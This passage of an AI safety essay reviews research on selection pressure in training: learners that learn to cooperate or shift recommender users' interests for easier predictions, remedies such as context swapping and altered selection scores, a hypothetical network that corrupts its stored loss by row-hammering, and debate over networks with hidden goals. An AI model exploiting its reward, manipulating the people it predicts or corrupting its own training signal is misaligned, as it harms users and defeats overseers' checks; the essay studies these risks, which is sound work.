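Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It copies both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate, then randomly adjusts the settings. In these tests, each learner's score was its loss or reward on the last step before the comparison.

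With large populations, learners often failed both tests. In the guessing test, the guess of a learner with a high learning rate might jump above 0.5 by chance. The learner's next loss will probably be lower because the first number is now zero, so selection may copy the learner, along with the guess that made the task easier. Such lucky jumps are more likely in a large population. More frequent comparisons also made failures more common, because they gave more chances for selection.

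One explanation is that selection depends on reward over a longer period than the learners' own training does. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing the copying step with REINFORCE, applied to the total reward over one or more rounds. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one round.

Population-based training, however, could produce cooperation even when it compared agents after every round. Krueger and colleagues give an example in which five agents all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so selection copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original defector gets −0.5 and the copy gets 0.5, so selection replaces one defector with another. After that, both defectors get −0.5, and the cooperators start to replace them. Selection can favor cooperation without measuring any effect on the future because an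 agent's current policy is correlated with what it did in the previous round.

A similar connection misled Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, even though there was no population or selection and the discount factor was again zero.

Defecting usually earns −0.5 when the agent mostly defects, so the estimated value of defecting falls, while cooperating usually earns 0 when the agent mostly cooperates. The two estimates can stay close together, with the agent cooperating most of the time. Ten of 30 runs ended this way. The effect needed a particular starting point, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

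An agent that could observe its last move would learn that defecting earns 0.5 more reward whichever move it made last, and the confusion would disappear. A world model with a good memory should therefore avoid this failure. The failure is related to Byrnes's example of people secretly trading on a model's forecasts, where an influence the model can't observe also distorts what it learns.

These results matter for safety methods that depend on short-sighted training. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward, so that it doesn't learn multi-step plans that exploit the reward. The reward reflects how promising the action seems for the future, without using feedback on what happened afterwards. If developers then kept the agents with the best long-term results, they could favour the plans the training was supposed to prevent.

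### Context swapping and the recommender

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner gets the benefit of anything it does to raise later reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates then lowers its own reward by 0.5 and raises that of the next learner in that copy by 1, so cooperation loses most of its advantage under selection.

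Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten agents compared for selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment came closer to selecting agents by prediction loss. A small neural network learned to predict which of ten types of article a user would click on. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training selected among 20 networks for prediction accuracy.

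Selection made the networks learn faster and predict more accurately. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. At the same level of accuracy, selection led to more change only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it led to less change, so only fairly good predictors seem to have exploited the effect.

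Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the environment began with the same users but diverged as training went on, so a network that suited one copy could do badly in another.

Farquhar and colleagues later ran a version of this experiment 100 times. Swapping initially slowed learning, and therefore the change in interests, but it eventually made predictions more accurate and changed interests more. They also point out that swapping only weakens the incentive, because learners eventually return to the same copies.

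Their own remedy was to change the selection score. They still trained each network on real clicks, but scored it on interests that its recommendations hadn't changed, such as the users' original ones. This reduced the change in interests without noticeably harming accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still changed, though, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations had some effect.

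### Choosing agents by prediction loss

Neither study used an agent like Dreamer, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in one, but selection would work the same way.

Suppose a developer trains two agents in the two-room environment, both with perfect models. The first enters the quiet room in 10% of episodes, has a prediction loss of 0.624 on its own recordings, and earns an average reward of 1.18. The second enters the quiet room in 30% of episodes, has a loss of 0.485, and earns an average reward of 1.14. If the developer keeps the agent with the lower loss, they keep the one that earns less reward. If they repeat this over many generations, selection will keep favouring agents that enter the quiet room more often, even though each agent's own training pushes it towards the noisy one.

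The result of selection depends heavily on which recordings the developer uses. Suppose instead that the developer evaluates both agents' models on the same test set, with half of its episodes from each room. Two perfect models now get the same loss, whatever their policies do. But if one agent has never seen the coin and its model gives heads a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.602, compared with 0.347 for a model that has learned the coin's probabilities. Selection then favours the agent that visited the noisy room. A shared test set removes the advantage of collecting easy data, but it can favour policies that collect data resembling the test set.

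| How the policy changes, or the developer chooses it | Can its effect on prediction loss influence the result? |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on task reward | No |
| Policy gradient on a reward that includes the model's error | Yes |
| Selection by loss on each agent's own recordings | Yes |
| Selection by loss on shared recordings | Only through what the model learned from its own data |
| Selection by real task reward | Only where predictability affects reward |

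The Dreamer papers compare agents mainly by task score, which avoids the most direct form of the problem. A developer might still use prediction loss to stop unpromising runs early, because it is available long before the policy learns the task. If each run collects its own data, this also selects for policies that visit predictable places. The effect will be small if the developer chooses once among a few similar runs, and larger if an automated search makes thousands of such choices.

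### Backpropagation and trial and error

Byrnes makes a related argument about the world model itself. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the program's operations to calculate how the loss depends on each weight. Trial and error instead changes the weights, runs the program again and keeps the changes that lower the loss.

The difference matters if a network can influence its score in a way the programmer didn't intend. Byrnes's example is row-hammering, in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that nearby ones change value. If a certain setting of the weights $w$ happens to do this and corrupts the stored loss, the number the computer stores, $F(w)$, differs from the loss the programmer defined, $f(w)$. Backpropagation updates the weights using $\nabla f$, which doesn't reflect the corruption, while trial and error selects weights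 using $F$.

If a network developed this trick while training by backpropagation, further training would therefore be as likely to remove it as to improve it, whereas trial and error would keep and refine it. Byrnes acknowledges that the corruption could also disturb the gradient calculation, but he doesn't expect this to systematically make the trick more effective.

In Krueger and colleagues' tests, too, gradient descent optimized $f$, the loss on fixed recordings, while selection optimized $F$, the loss after the recordings have responded to the learner. The Q-learning failures show that optimizing $f$ can also go wrong when the data leave out something important.

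This protection applies to Dreamer's world model but not fully to its actor. DreamerV3 trains its actor with Reinforce, a form of trial and error inside the world model, so training will reinforce any trick that raises the predicted return. Most such tricks are model exploitation.

### Goals that nobody selected for

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected to Byrnes that the training signal doesn't determine what a trained network will do. Training might produce a network that tries to affect the world even though nobody selected it for doing so. For example, the network might contain a search process with its own goal and perform well in training because that serves the goal. Hubinger thinks this could happen because such a network is a simple solution, and training tends to find simple solutions.

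Byrnes replied that this argument is more convincing for an agent than for a world model. A robot that runs a factory has to plan, perhaps to find a new supplier or repair itself. Once a network can plan, it might do as well in training with a very simple goal as with the goal its designers wanted. A world model only has to work out what was in a recording. Byrnes expects that a network that can't plan real actions would be simpler and predict just as well.

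He also accepts some kinds of search inside a world model. For example, a network might try several interpretations of a blurry image and keep the one that works best. If its criterion is slightly wrong, the network will make bad predictions until training corrects the criterion. He worries about calculations that the network performs because of their effects outside the program. He sees nothing in gradient descent that would encourage this in a world model, but describes that view as a low-confidence hunch.

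Hubinger and Byrnes ultimately disagreed about whether planning requires extra machinery. Hubinger thinks it may require little beyond the abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. Byrnes thinks it probably does require extra machinery, but he isn't very certain. He is also more optimistic about world models that researchers can inspect more easily than the deep neural networks used in Dreamer and MuZero.

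Neither the experiments above nor the path test can settle this. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma has only one parameter, so it can't encode a hidden goal. The path test describes what an optimal policy would gain from, but a trained network may be far from optimal or behave differently in new situations. Hubinger's objection therefore limits what anyone can conclude from a correct diagram. But it applies to neural networks in general, and gives no particular reason to expect a policy to prefer predictable rooms.

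### The motives of the rest of the agent

Byrnes concedes that even proving the world model safe would be a tiny step towards showing that the whole agent is safe. The advanced AI he worries about has the same main parts as Dreamer, and all those parts keep learning after deployment.

Byrnes's threat model has the same two weak points he found in LeCun's design. The reward may not capture what people want, and the critic may misjudge future reward. He expects developers to try simple rewards, such as one that counts only correct answers to maths problems, long before anyone knows how to write a safe one.

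One of his examples starts with a change in the world model. An agent that has behaved helpfully for seven years reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything is conscious. Its critic learned to value people under the old description of the world, and under the new one the critic no longer ranks human lives above those of ants.

In Dreamer's terms, learning has changed the latent states that the critic evaluates. Whether the new states predict the world better or worse than the old ones, the agent's choices can change without any gradient from the prediction loss reaching the actor. If the environment gives a reward that depends on how the agent treats people, further training can correct the critic. In Byrnes's scenario, the agent may act before the critic is corrected, or the reward may never have covered the case.

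This is a more serious version of the problem with DreamFormer and V-JEPA 2, where prediction training helped determine which outcomes counted as equal. A stop-gradient between the world model and the critic would not prevent it, because the critic would still receive the new latent states. Freezing the world model would prevent it, but the agent could then no longer learn about changes in the world.

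Byrnes suggests looking for remedies that connect people's intentions directly to the critic, such as searching the world model for the concepts that matter to people and tying the agent's motivation to them. Those concepts would have to keep their meaning as the model learns.
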